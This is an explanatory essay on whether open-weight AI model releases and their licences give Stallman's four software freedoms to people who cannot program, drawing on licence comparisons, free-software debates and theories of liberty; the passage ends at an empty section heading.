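# Can open-weight AI models give software freedom to people who do not program?

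## What is software freedom, and what is an open-weight model?

Software freedom is users' control over the programs they use. Richard Stallman, an American programmer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a movement around the idea in the 1980s. "Free" here refers to liberty, not price. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Since 2023 many companies have published models this way, often under licences that appear to grant the rights Stallman wanted every user to have.

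Most people who might download such a model cannot program. How useful the rights are to them depends on what they want to control. They may want to control the model itself, such as what it answers and what it refuses. Or they may want to control the other software on their computers by having a model write and change programs for them. A model might serve the second purpose very well even if its owner cannot understand or change how the model itself works.

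### From a jammed printer to four freedoms

Around 1980, Xerox gave a laser printer to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Stallman worked. It printed a page a second, but it was a converted office copier that jammed constantly, and nobody noticed because nobody stood next to it. In *Free Software*, a speech at New York University, Stallman (2001) said the lab's programmers wanted the computer that ran the printer to alert everyone waiting for a printout, so that one of them would clear the jam. They could not add this feature because Xerox had supplied the printer's program only in the form that the machine runs, and would not hand over the form that programmers read and edit. Printouts continued to take an hour or two. Stallman later asked a man at Carnegie Mellon University for a copy of the readable version, but the man refused because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

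The lab's staff had the skill to write their own operating system, but they could not fix the printer's software because they had neither its source code nor permission to change it. Someone who downloads a model today and cannot program is in roughly the opposite position, with the files and the permission but no training in how to use them. Stallman's idea began as an answer to the programmers' problem, so it is unclear how much of it applies to people who cannot program.

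Stallman left his job in January 1984 to write GNU, a complete operating system that everyone would be free to copy and change, and in 1985 he set up a charity, the Free Software Foundation, to support the work. The earliest known definition of free software is a short passage he wrote for the first issue of the Foundation's *GNU's Bulletin* (1986). It includes the freedom to copy a program and pass it on to one's neighbours, and the freedom to change the program so that the user controls it instead of being controlled by it. Changing the program requires access to its source code. Stallman also listed "understanding" among the things the Foundation wanted to free from restriction, but he did not mention a freedom to run the program.

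Two freedoms later became four, though the movement's account of when does not quite match what it printed at the time. A footnote in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the current text of the definition, dates three numbered freedoms to "around 1990". The drafters later realised that they needed to mention running the program explicitly. They put this freedom first because it was more basic than the others, and numbered it 0 to avoid renumbering them. Yet in January 1992 the Free Software Foundation's *GNU's Bulletin* (1992) still promised users "two specific freedoms", to copy and to change, and treated studying the source and sharing changes as consequences of these. The GNU website listed three freedoms in 1996. Greve (1998), in *History and Philosophy of the GNU Project*, a speech given in Germany that December, put a right to use a program ahead of the rights to copy and change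 it, and by May 2001 Stallman was explaining "Freedom Zero" by name to an audience in New York. The GNU Project gives no exact year for the addition, but it probably dates from the late 1990s.

The late arrival of freedom 0 made little difference for ordinary programs. Stallman told the same audience that the right to run a program follows legally from the other three freedoms, and that most programs, including proprietary ones, grant it anyway. Free software was different because users could also change and share it. So in the original sense of the term, a user who may only run a program has no software freedom. But some developers publish models with use restrictions, which are licence terms that forbid listed purposes or classes of user. Users have to check whether they are allowed to run these models.

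### What the four freedoms require

In their present form the freedoms are these:

- Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program as one wishes, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1 is the freedom to study how the program works and to change it.
- Freedom 2 is the freedom to give or sell exact copies to others.
- Freedom 3 is the freedom to give or sell copies of one's changed version.

Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on source code, the text that programmers write in a programming language. Stallman compared such a language to "English combined with algebra" in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*. Another program, usually a compiler, translates the source code into an executable, a long series of numbers that a computer can run efficiently but people can barely read. In the source code of the Xerox program, the missing feature might have taken a few lines that sent a message to each user in the queue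 if the sensor reported a jam. Someone with only the executable would first have needed to work out which of its numbers dealt with paper.

The GNU Project defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". This is the form the developer edits, so a deliberately scrambled version does not qualify. Freedom 1 includes the freedom to use the changed version in place of the original, so users of a device that blocks its owner's modified version lack that freedom in practice, even when the source is public. Freedom 0 means that nobody forbids or prevents a user from running the program. It does not guarantee that the program is useful or will work on any particular machine. A free licence must also permit commercial use, and the developer must not be able to revoke it from users who have done nothing wrong. Stallman counts a program as nonfree if any of the four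 freedoms is missing.

Stallman sorts the freedoms by who exercises them. Freedoms 0 and 1 give each user individual control, which is the power to make a program do their own computing as they wish. Freedoms 2 and 3 give any group of users collective control, which lets them change a program together and share the result. If the MIT programmers had received the source code, they could have added the jam message for their own laboratory, which would have been individual control. Sending the improved version to other laboratories with the same printer would have been collective control, and the recipients would not have had to write any code.

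A program can be released with these freedoms and reach its users without them. MIT released the X Window System, software for drawing windows on a screen, under a permissive licence, which let others make proprietary versions. Computer manufacturers adapted it to their machines and shipped it as an executable, under the same non-disclosure agreements as the rest of their systems. X was free software under MIT's terms, but Stallman points out in *The GNU Project* that most of its users were running proprietary copies. He considered this a failure because he measured freedom by what the average user had. The same measure suits the question about non-programmers, because it depends on the freedoms people end up with rather than the terms of release.

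His remedy was copyleft. The author keeps the copyright and uses it to let everyone run, copy and change the program and distribute changed versions, on the condition that they add no restrictions. Anyone who distributes a changed version, or a larger program that includes the original, must make it free as well. The GNU General Public License puts these terms into legal form. Copyleft protects the four freedoms but is not one of them, and the GNU Project also accepts programs under permissive licences as free.

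No software licence gives users control over computing they do on someone else's machine. Stallman calls doing one's own computing on a server that someone else controls Service as a Software Substitute, or SaaSS. In his example, a user sends an English text to a server, which returns it in Spanish. The server's operator controls the translation and holds the text, while the user cannot inspect, change or copy the translation program, even if every program on the server is free software. A chatbot on a company's website is likewise SaaSS, whether its model is secret or available for anyone to download.

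"Open source" is a later term for almost the same programs. Some members of the free software movement began to promote it in 1998. According to Greve, companies had taken "free" to mean "no money", and the new term was meant to avoid alarming them. The Open Source Initiative, founded the same year, maintains a definition with ten criteria for licences, and the GNU Project accepts that nearly all open source programs are free software. Supporters of the two terms disagree about why users should have these permissions. Stallman holds that users have a right to the four freedoms, while advocates of open source, as he describes them, recommend the same permissions to companies for their practical benefits. A person who cannot program may get those benefits, such as more reliable software, without having any control over the software. Evidence that open weights make models better or cheaper would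 therefore not show that they make anyone free in Stallman's sense.

### The parts of a language model

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The program that runs it cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. This gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. In symbols, the probabilities are f(x; w), where x is the text so far, w is the set of weights, and f is the architecture.

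The architecture is the plan of the calculation: how many layers there are, how large each one is, and what happens in what order. It fits in a fairly short piece of code. The weights take up far more space, since a model can have billions of them. At two bytes each, eight billion weights make a file of about sixteen gigabytes. A working model needs both, because the architecture produces nonsense without the weights, and the weights are a meaningless list until the architecture specifies how to use them.

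Training produces the weights. The training code first sets them to random numbers. It then takes a passage from the training data, calculates probabilities for each next token, and compares them with the token that actually came next. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L, where L measures the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text. They usually then train the model further, on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. The result also depends on the settings they choose. In slides for a 2025 talk, the Free Software Foundation listed several, including the starting values of the weights,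 the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step.

The last part, often called inference code, is the program that runs the finished model. It is ordinary software with source code, and the four freedoms apply to it unchanged. One such program can run many models.

A model differs from the programs Stallman had in mind because nobody writes its weights. If a model refuses a harmless request, a programmer can't find and delete a line in the file to fix it. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and this produces another set of numbers as hard to read as the first.

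### Closed, open-weight and fully open releases

Developers differ in how many of these parts they publish. In a closed release, they publish none of the essential parts, and users reach the model through a server. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are the best-known example. Using them is SaaSS by Stallman's definition.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes at least the model's weights, normally with its architecture and some code for running it. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is an Open-Weight Model?* describes this as a release of the model's "core components", which people can then run, study and modify on their own computers. The entry does not specify which components are core, and this is the main difficulty in defining the term. Meta was among the first large companies to release a language model in this way. It published the weights and inference code of LLaMA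 in February 2023, under a licence that the Open Source Initiative does not accept as open source (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). Young gives the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a current example with less restrictive terms. DeepSeek does not publish their training data.

A fully open release adds the training data and training code. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, are an example. An outsider with enough computing power could in principle repeat the whole training process, or repeat it with different data.

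Weights resemble an executable in some ways and source code in others. Training turns data and code into weights much as a compiler turns source code into an executable, and both weights and executables are long lists of numbers that people cannot read. By this comparison, an open-weight model is a program without its source. But developers seldom alter an executable directly, whereas they routinely alter weights by fine-tuning, which makes weights look more like the preferred form for making changes. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, published by the Open Source Initiative, reports that a "heated debate" followed when the organization drafted a section on what that form is for machine learning.

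Free software advocates have also found the question complicated. In a 2023 post to a GNU mailing list, the writer, apparently Stallman, tentatively concluded that it is not crucial whether models are data or something closer to an executable. He argued that developers should release models under a free licence because they are part of what controls the system's behaviour, but he knew of no developers who had done so. By 2025 the Free Software Foundation was drafting its own criteria. According to the summary of its talk *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, the talk would explain why defining user freedom in machine learning differs from defining software freedom. In April 2026, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the Foundation listed what users need to control such computing: the complete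 training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code of the software. An open-weight release supplies only some of these. The table below sets each freedom beside the parts of a model that it seems to involve.

| Freedom | What a user needs for an ordinary program | Parts of a model involved | Where the match is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: run for any purpose | The executable, and a licence with no limits on purpose | Weights, architecture, running program | Whether permission with use restrictions is worth much to an ordinary user; a computer too small for the model leaves the right intact but useless |
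| 1: study and change | The source code | Weights for fine-tuning; training data and training code for repeating the original training | Which part is the preferred form for making changes, given that people can retrain weights but can hardly read them |
| 2: share exact copies | The source code and the executable | Weights, architecture, running program; perhaps training data | Whether a complete copy includes the data, some of which the developer may have no right to pass on |
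| 3: share changed copies | The changed source code and executable | The changed weights | Whether the next user also needs the examples behind the change |

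## Does software freedom mean anything to people who cannot program?

Free software advocates and their critics were arguing about whether software freedom matters to non-programmers long before anyone could download a language model. They argued about ordinary programs, such as browsers and text editors, where everybody agrees what the source code is. In his 2001 speech in New York, Stallman addressed listeners who might never write a program by comparing programs to recipes. A cook with a friend's recipe can leave out an ingredient, add mushrooms or use less salt, and can make "bigger changes according to your skill". But while nearly anyone can put less salt in a stew, someone who has never programmed will struggle to find an equally easy change in a browser's source code.

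### What the critics say

Being able to change a program's source code did not make it interesting to James Maguire, an editor quoted in *GNU/Linux*, Byfield's (2008) column on source code and human rights. "If I can't grab it off the shelf, I can't use it," Maguire said, half-joking.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell developed this attitude into a full argument in *software freedom without programmers*, a 2020 blog post headed "No Thanks". He wrote that software freedom looks to outsiders like "coder entitlement", a demand that nobody ever say no to a programmer. Most people, he argued, find it a chore to install, upgrade and back up software, and would rather pay someone else to do it. As evidence, he cited the commercial success of three slogans. Salesforce, which runs sales software for other companies on its own servers, advertised "No Software". Firms such as Bubble sold "No Code" tools for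 building web applications without programming. Companies offering virtual private networks, which hide people's internet traffic, promised "No Logs", meaning no record of that traffic. Mitchell thought these firms gave people the benefits of computing without asking them to join programmers' culture. Free software, he wrote, had only occasionally given them even "what software people project that they want".

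Sales are good evidence of what people will pay for, but weaker evidence of how much control they have. A Salesforce customer still depends on Salesforce's programmers, and a VPN customer cannot inspect the company's servers to check whether it keeps its promise. Mitchell himself asked whether the three slogans added up to software freedom and answered "No, emphatically not." He complained that the movement had invited people to think of freedom in terms of software when they had other things to do.

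*A Free Software Manifesto For All Of Us* (2006) argued that for almost everyone, software freedom means at most being able to switch programs without losing time, data or settings. That requires open file formats and communication protocols, but not source code.

Protesilaos Stavrou's criticism comes from inside the movement, and the Free Software Foundation has published an interview with him in *Working together for free software*. In *Accessibility and software freedom* (2023), Stavrou wrote that giving a non-technical user source code and a free licence "does not bestow upon them effective freedom". He argues that without good manuals and usable interfaces, such users never discover what the program could do and cannot make the changes the licence permits. He describes a typical README, the file that introduces a program, as five lines telling the reader to run obscure commands. He thinks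 developers have a duty to teach by writing in everyday language for the least experienced reader and giving realistic examples.

Mahmoud Mazouz, in *Source code is not enough* (2022), looked at how much effort it takes to change a program even when the source is available. His first example was Aseprite, a program for drawing game graphics. Its developers sell a ready-to-run copy for $20 and also publish the source code, which anyone may compile for personal use but not redistribute. Mazouz thought most users bought the copy. Compiling can fail because other software on the computer is too old or too new, it can take a long time on a cheap machine, and the user has to do it again for each new version.

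People who want to change a program also have to understand its code, which can be difficult. Mazouz gave the example of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose main source file had 55 dense lines and one nearly unreadable comment. He argued that if the Free Software Foundation rejects scrambled source code because people cannot decipher it, then "any sufficiently complex and unapproachable FOSS program is equally unfree" (FOSS means free and open source software). Graham, writing as a developer, made a similar complaint in *Criticising the Four Freedoms* that nothing in free software obliges anyone to write comprehensible code, and that without it the freedoms are "only hypothetical". The changed version also needs upkeep. For example, volunteers maintained a link between the Haskell programming language and LLVM, a large collection of compiler components. In October 2022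 Haskell's package archive still offered the link for LLVM 9, released in 2019, although LLVM had reached version 15.

These critics distinguish a legal right to change a program from a usable one. A user has the legal right if no law or licence forbids the change. The right is usable if that particular user could get the change made at a price they can afford and in the time they have.

### What the advocates answer

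The free software movement's case never depended on everyone learning to program. Slides for a 2023 talk at LibrePlanet, the Free Software Foundation's conference, called that "not a reasonable request". In *The GNU Manifesto* (1985), Stallman wrote that users who needed a change could make it themselves "or hire any available programmer or company", and would no longer be "at the mercy of" whoever owned the source code. He expected service companies to compete on quality and price, and to sell hand-holding, his term for doing easy things for people who did not know how. He conceded that a user might still find no competent person to hire, but said this was not the fault of how software was distributed.

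A blog post, *Free Software is important for non-programmers as well* (2023), makes the same argument using plumbing as an analogy. Suppose a company installs pipes that no other plumber's tools fit. The householder could not have worked on ordinary pipes either, but now cannot hire anyone else if the company closes, raises its prices or has no appointment for two months. The post concludes that free software matters more to non-programmers than to programmers, because a programmer could, with enough time, write a replacement, while everyone else depends on the people they can hire.

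The comparison is convincing about dependence, but it understates the cost of hiring a programmer. Pipes are much the same from house to house, so a second plumber can start at once. A programmer has to understand an unfamiliar program before changing it, and the customer pays for those hours. Few private users would pay for a day of professional work to have one menu rearranged. But unlike a plumbing repair, a software repair that one person has paid for can be copied by everyone else for almost nothing.

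Collective control relies on programmers doing work that other users benefit from. The *Manifesto* proposed that users with similar needs form groups, pay dues and contract with programming companies. More often, volunteers do the work and non-programmers pay nothing. Even Mazouz acknowledged that if Aseprite's licence allowed redistribution, somebody could compile it for many users at a much lower cost each. Byfield, who could barely write a one-line program, argued in Datamation that members of free software projects act as "representatives of all users" when they fix a bug. He compared the right to modify software with freedom of expression, which protects even people who have no immediate use for it. "Representatives" is a generous word, since users do not elect these volunteers and cannot make them accept a request, but users do get the fixes. The Free Software Foundation's *I didn't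 get free software until I became a reverse engineer* (2025) concedes that free software "might just be a subculture for tinkerers", but argues that a few tinkerers can do a great deal of good.

Advocates also argue that software freedom deters abuse. Stallman argues that a proprietary developer's power over its users tempts it to mistreat them, for example by building in surveillance. If the source is public, outsiders can find such a feature and release a fork, a separately maintained version of the program, without it. This gives developers a reason to behave well, which benefits even users who have never heard of forks. Mazouz doubted that this works so reliably. He wrote that publishing source code does not guarantee that anyone examines it, and he credited the good privacy record of most free software to its developers' culture and personal views. His LLVM example also shows how hard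 it is for a small group to keep up with a large project. The threat of a fork is probably most effective for programs with many users and a manageable amount of code.

### Three accounts of freedom

Philosophers disagree about what freedom is, and whether the advocates' replies succeed depends partly on who is right.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 Oxford lecture, Isaiah Berlin described "negative" liberty as the area within which people can act without interference from others. He argued that inability does not reduce this liberty, since nobody has coerced a man who cannot jump ten feet into the air or understand the darker pages of Hegel. "Mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom," Berlin wrote. By this standard, a non-programmer with a free program is as free as a programmer. Berlin also asked "What is freedom to those who cannot make use of it?" and accepted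 that people may need medicine or education first, but he refused to call those goods freedom. He would probably have told Stavrou that good manuals are valuable, but that a user without them lacks something other than liberty.

Berlin wrote that people are unfree when others prevent them from doing what they "could otherwise do". By this definition, a ban on copying proprietary software restricts the freedom of anyone who can copy a file. A ban on modifying the software takes nothing directly from people who could not modify it anyway, but it stops them from paying or asking someone who could. So if Berlin is right, non-programmers lose the freedom to change a program mainly because the ban restricts the people who could change it for them.

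In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires more than the absence of interference. Berlin pictured free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who has so far left them all open but can shut any of them at will, so people walk through only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls this domination, and his classic case is a slave with a kindly master. A proprietary developer may treat its customers very well and still be able to remove a feature tomorrow, and on Pettit's account those customers are already less free. He says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger". A credible fork adds danger, because a developer who abuses its users may lose them. Non-programmers can share in this protection if they can install the fork.

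This account fits Stallman's language best. He calls the developer's power over users "unjust in itself" and treats the temptation to abuse it as an additional problem. Pettit likewise objects to the power that even a kindly master holds. But Stallman also says that freedom means "having control over your own life", and the Free Software Foundation tells readers of its website that they have "full control" over the software they depend on. People can escape a master without gaining that much control, and someone who cannot program can usually believe only the promise of escape.

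Pettit's theory also raises two difficulties for the movement. First, he holds that people who are incapable of taking an option are not candidates for freedom in that choice. A non-programmer therefore cannot be free, in his sense, in choosing whether to rewrite a program personally, but can be free in choosing which version to install or whom to hire. Second, free licences are not the only defence against a powerful seller. In *Freedom in the market* (2006), Pettit argued that the republican view is not hostile to commerce. A company whose customers can leave at any time with all their files has much less power over them than one that keeps those files in a secret format, which supports the 2006 manifesto's case for open formats. Conversely, a free program that only one person understands may give that person power over its users.

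In *Development as Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) is concerned with "the real freedoms that people enjoy", meaning what they are actually able to do and be. He values wealth as a means to such freedoms, and a software licence can be judged the same way. By this measure, the right to change a program is of little use to people who can neither edit the code nor get anyone to do it for them. A proprietary program with clear settings could give them more freedom. *Free Software that you can't customise is not truly Free Software* describes how players modified Minecraft, a proprietary game whose developers distributed it in scrambled form, and built a large collection of additions. But legal rights also matter to Sen, who lists political and civil rights, education and health care among the things real freedoms depend on. Minecraft's players also relied on a company that chose to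 tolerate their changes, which Pettit would count against their freedom.

The three accounts explain why Mazouz and the Free Software Foundation disagree about unreadable code. Scrambled source code and devices that block their owners' changes are deliberate obstacles, but the difficulty of a merely complicated program is not. Berlin and Pettit give reasons to treat these cases differently. The difference matters less for Sen, because the user is equally unable to change the program in either case.

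Mitchell's argument from what people want does not show that they are free without source code. Berlin pointed out that if freedom were only getting what one prefers, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Mitchell may still be right that software freedom ranks low among most people's needs, and Berlin also said that individual freedom is not everyone's primary need.

### One missing file type

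In eContact!, an online journal of electroacoustic music, Nettingsmeier describes wanting to open sound files whose names ended in ".amb" in a free audio program. The program did not offer them for import, although the component it used to read sound files was supposed to support the format. Nettingsmeier did not know C++, the language the program was written in, but looked through the source code and found a list of accepted file endings. After adding ".amb" to the list and rebuilding the program, Nettingsmeier could import the files. The repair took five minutes, including uploading the change for others.

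Suppose a musician with the same files has never seen source code. She might manage the edit herself by following written instructions, but she would not have known there was a list to look for, and any of Mazouz's compiling problems could stop her. She could pay a programmer, and the bill might be small because the change is one line. If the first programmer asked too much, she could try another. Or she might only have to wait. If the project accepts the change that Nettingsmeier uploaded, she receives it with the next version. If the project refuses, someone has to reapply the change to each new version, or she has to keep using an old one.

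The missing line may be just as short in a proprietary program, but only the company can add it. The licence may also forbid outsiders to investigate how the program works. GetGNULinux's *What about source code?* quotes Microsoft's terms for Windows: "You may not reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble the software." Such a term also deters any programmer she might have hired. She can ask the company for the feature, though the *Manifesto* warns that if too few customers share a problem, the vendor "will tell you to get lost". If the file format is open, she can convert her files or move to another program. The company may also add the feature next week, in which case she will have it sooner than the musician with the free program.

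In that last case, by Sen's measure, she has more freedom with the proprietary program, at least for this feature, because it lets her open her files. Pettit would note that she has the feature because the company chose to provide it, and that the company can take it away. Berlin would ask whether anyone had stood in her way. The proprietary licence did if she had found a programmer willing to help and it blocked that help, while nobody stood in her way with the free program, even if she never managed to open a file.

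### Direct, delegated and collective exercise

The musician had three possible routes: to make the change herself, to have someone make it for her, or to benefit from a group's work. The same test applies to each of the four freedoms. For an ordinary free program, the answers are roughly these:

| Freedom | Directly | By delegation | Collectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: run for any purpose | Yes, if it is easy to install and the computer can run it | A friend or technician installs it | Volunteers prepare ready-to-run versions |
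| 1: study and change | Seldom, beyond settings and small edits | Yes, for people who can pay or who know a programmer | Yes, if enough others want the change |
| 2: share exact copies | Yes | Seldom necessary | Volunteers host copies for everyone |
| 3: share changed copies | Yes, once someone has made a changed version | The programmer publishes the change | A project distributes it to all its users |

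Non-programmers can therefore exercise freedoms 0 and 2 much as programmers do. Freedom 1 is hard for them, and they can seldom exercise freedom 3 until somebody has exercised freedom 1.

How often non-programmers study or change software themselves (freedom 1) depends partly on the program. Frederickson (2020), an advocate, admits in *Free software is not enough* that critics "kind of have a point", because most people would not know where to start. He also quotes an account of an early version of Emacs, a text editor that its users can extend. Secretaries who believed they could not program learned to do so by following a manual that explained how to add commands but never mentioned programming. This is one anecdote about software designed to be extended, but it suggests that some people who "cannot program" have just lacked a suitable program or manual.

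Delegation gives users control only if they can explain what they want, judge whether they got it, and replace the helper if they did not. Someone who depends on the only programmer who understands a program is in much the same position as a proprietary developer's customer. George London, in *AI Agents Could Make Free Software Matter Again* (2026), proposes coding agents as a new kind of delegate, and the same conditions apply to them. Members of a group that shares a program need some influence over the group's decisions, or at least the ability to leave with a working copy of the program and join people who will maintain it differently.

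## What do model licences allow, and what can a licence not give?

A volunteer, a hired programmer or a coding agent can lawfully change a model for someone else only if the licence permits it. This is rarely a problem with ordinary free programs, because most use one of a few well-known licences, all of which grant Stallman's four freedoms. Model licences vary much more. Some grant all four freedoms, others forbid particular uses, and a few forbid commercial use.

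### The terms

The two simplest licences come from ordinary software. The MIT License lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as the copyright notice and the licence text stay with it. The Apache License 2.0 gives the same permissions, adds a licence to the contributors' patents, and requires people who change a file to say so in it. Neither lists forbidden uses. DeepSeek chose the MIT License for its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models that August. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a move to Apache 2.0 for the Gemma models, which Google had previously released under its own stricter terms.

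Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has instead made its licence terms stricter. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the MIT text plus one condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the download page for the 2026 model, keeps this condition with the new model's name and adds another. If a company sells access to models as a service and its corporate group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source". In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*,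 reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Moonshot's newest model at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones before. Moonshot released the model's weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Since the terms changed between K2 and K3, anyone who downloads a Kimi model needs to read the licence for that version.

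These conditions hardly apply to a private user. But K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so someone at home will almost certainly use it through a company's server. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and estimates that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. A non-programmer's choice of host therefore depends on which companies have reached an agreement with Moonshot. When K3's weights were released, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

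Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025) permits most uses but sets conditions. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a licence, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who distributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and every user must follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy. The policy does not license multimodal models such as Llama 4, which take in images as well as text, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. They may still use products that others have built with these models. A retired teacher in Lyon can therefore chat with Llama 4 in a company's app, but she has no permission from Meta to run it on her own computer.

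Gemma models older than Gemma 4 remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which Google last modified on 1 April 2026. Users must also follow a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Google may end the agreement with anyone who breaks a term, and that person must then delete every copy of the model, including any versions they have modified. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. Google seems unable to do this to a file on an offline laptop, but it could ask a hosting company to cut off a customer.

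Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are a family of licences that restrict how a model can be used. One widely used version, OpenRAIL-M, comes from BigScience, an international research project that built the language model BLOOM. It lets anyone run, change, share and sell a model, but not use it for the purposes on an attached list. The first licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, also an OpenRAIL-M text, required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", so on paper even someone who preferred the old version had to try to switch.

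The strictest open-weight licences forbid commercial use. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, describes its licence for MiniMax M2.7 as "MIT-style", but according to BestHub it allows free use only for purposes such as personal research, learning and local experiments. Anyone who wants to charge for a product that uses the model or a fine-tuned version of it needs written permission. LG's licence for EXAONE 4.0 (2025) limits the model to research and education. An earlier EXAONE licence also claimed ownership of the model's output, so if a student had used the model to summarise her notes, LG would have owned the summary. LG later dropped that claim.

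The table compares these permissions. It leaves aside whether anyone can really study or change a model without its training data.

| Licence | 0: run for any purpose | 1: change | 2: share exact copies | 3: share changed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT; Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the licence text | Yes; Apache also requires a note of the changes |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Yes, but very large commercial products must display the name | Yes | Yes, with the licence text | Yes, with the licence text |
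| Kimi K3 licence | Not for larger companies that sell model access, unless Moonshot agrees | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |
| Llama 4 licence | No: a list of forbidden uses, a limit for very large companies, and no multimodal licence for EU residents | Yes, for those who have the licence | Yes, with "Built with Llama" | Yes, under a name that begins with "Llama" |
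| Gemma Terms (before Gemma 4) | No: a list of forbidden uses | Yes | Only with the use restrictions | Only with the use restrictions |
| OpenRAIL-M | No: a list of forbidden uses | Yes | Only with the use restrictions | Only with the use restrictions |
| EXAONE 4.0 licence | No: research and education only | For those purposes | For those purposes | For those purposes |

Only the first row clearly passes Stallman's test, which requires all four freedoms. Kimi K2 is a borderline case, and ScanCode LicenseDB classifies its licence as "Permissive". A hobbyist outside the EU would notice little difference between most of the rows. The differences matter when a licence prohibits her intended use, when she wants to earn money, or when she depends on a company that faces stricter licence terms than she does.

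### How restrictions pass to the next user

Use restrictions can pass from one user to the next, much as copyleft terms do. Suppose BigScience publishes a model under OpenRAIL-M, a second developer fine-tunes it to answer gardening questions, and a gardener downloads the result. The second developer must include BigScience's use restrictions in the new version's licence as an "enforceable provision", and must require the gardener to comply with them, even if the gardener has never heard of BigScience.

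The older Gemma terms are broader. They apply to anyone who offers Gemma through a website, and they define "Model Derivatives" to include any model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma. A model can therefore fall under Google's restrictions without containing any of Gemma's weights.

It is less clear who can enforce such terms. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, imagined that somebody used another company's version of a BigScience model to harass him online. He could not tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. The company has to make the restrictions enforceable, but it may not have to enforce them. Another lawyer, Kate Downing, doubted that courts would enforce ethical rules so vaguely worded. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague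 license rules legal no-ops?*, challenged critics to name the legal rule that would void such terms.

Some of the restrictions could affect everyday uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 308 licences that people had made with an online RAIL generator, which puts ten clauses into every licence. The ban on weapons will affect few private users, but another clause forbids fully automated decisions that create a binding obligation, which might cover a model that renews its owner's insurance unattended. A third forbids medical advice from a system without the necessary accreditation, and people often ask models about their health. About one licence in six also banned academic dishonesty, such as handing in a model's work as one's own. A non-programmer could easily break one of these terms without knowing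 it existed.

### How common the restrictions are

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, counted the licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2024. RAIL licences, which restrict how a model may be used, covered 41,700 repositories, second only to Apache with 66,402. The Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use, covered another 3,566. Together, the RAIL and Llama 2 licences covered about a quarter of the roughly 170,000 repositories counted.

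Their 2025 study covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It puts RAIL licences at 12.1% and open source licences at 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be far more than 650,000. On that reading, about 79,000 models had use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption. The number of models with these restrictions had risen, but their share had fallen by about half in little more than a year. Both counts give every model equal weight, however many people use it.

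More than a million models had no licence at all. If copyright covers weights, this is worse for users than any licence in the table, because the owner keeps every right they do not grant. These models can be downloaded like any others, so someone who does not know about licences would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Researchers know much less about whether people obey the terms. McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper is largely an argument for building tools to find out. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem by tracing models into the applications developers had built with them. In 35.5% of the cases they traced, the developers had dropped restrictive terms and published the application under a permissive licence. This suggests that restrictions often get lost before they reach the people furthest from the original developer, who include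 most non-programmers, though it does not show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

### The argument over freedom 0

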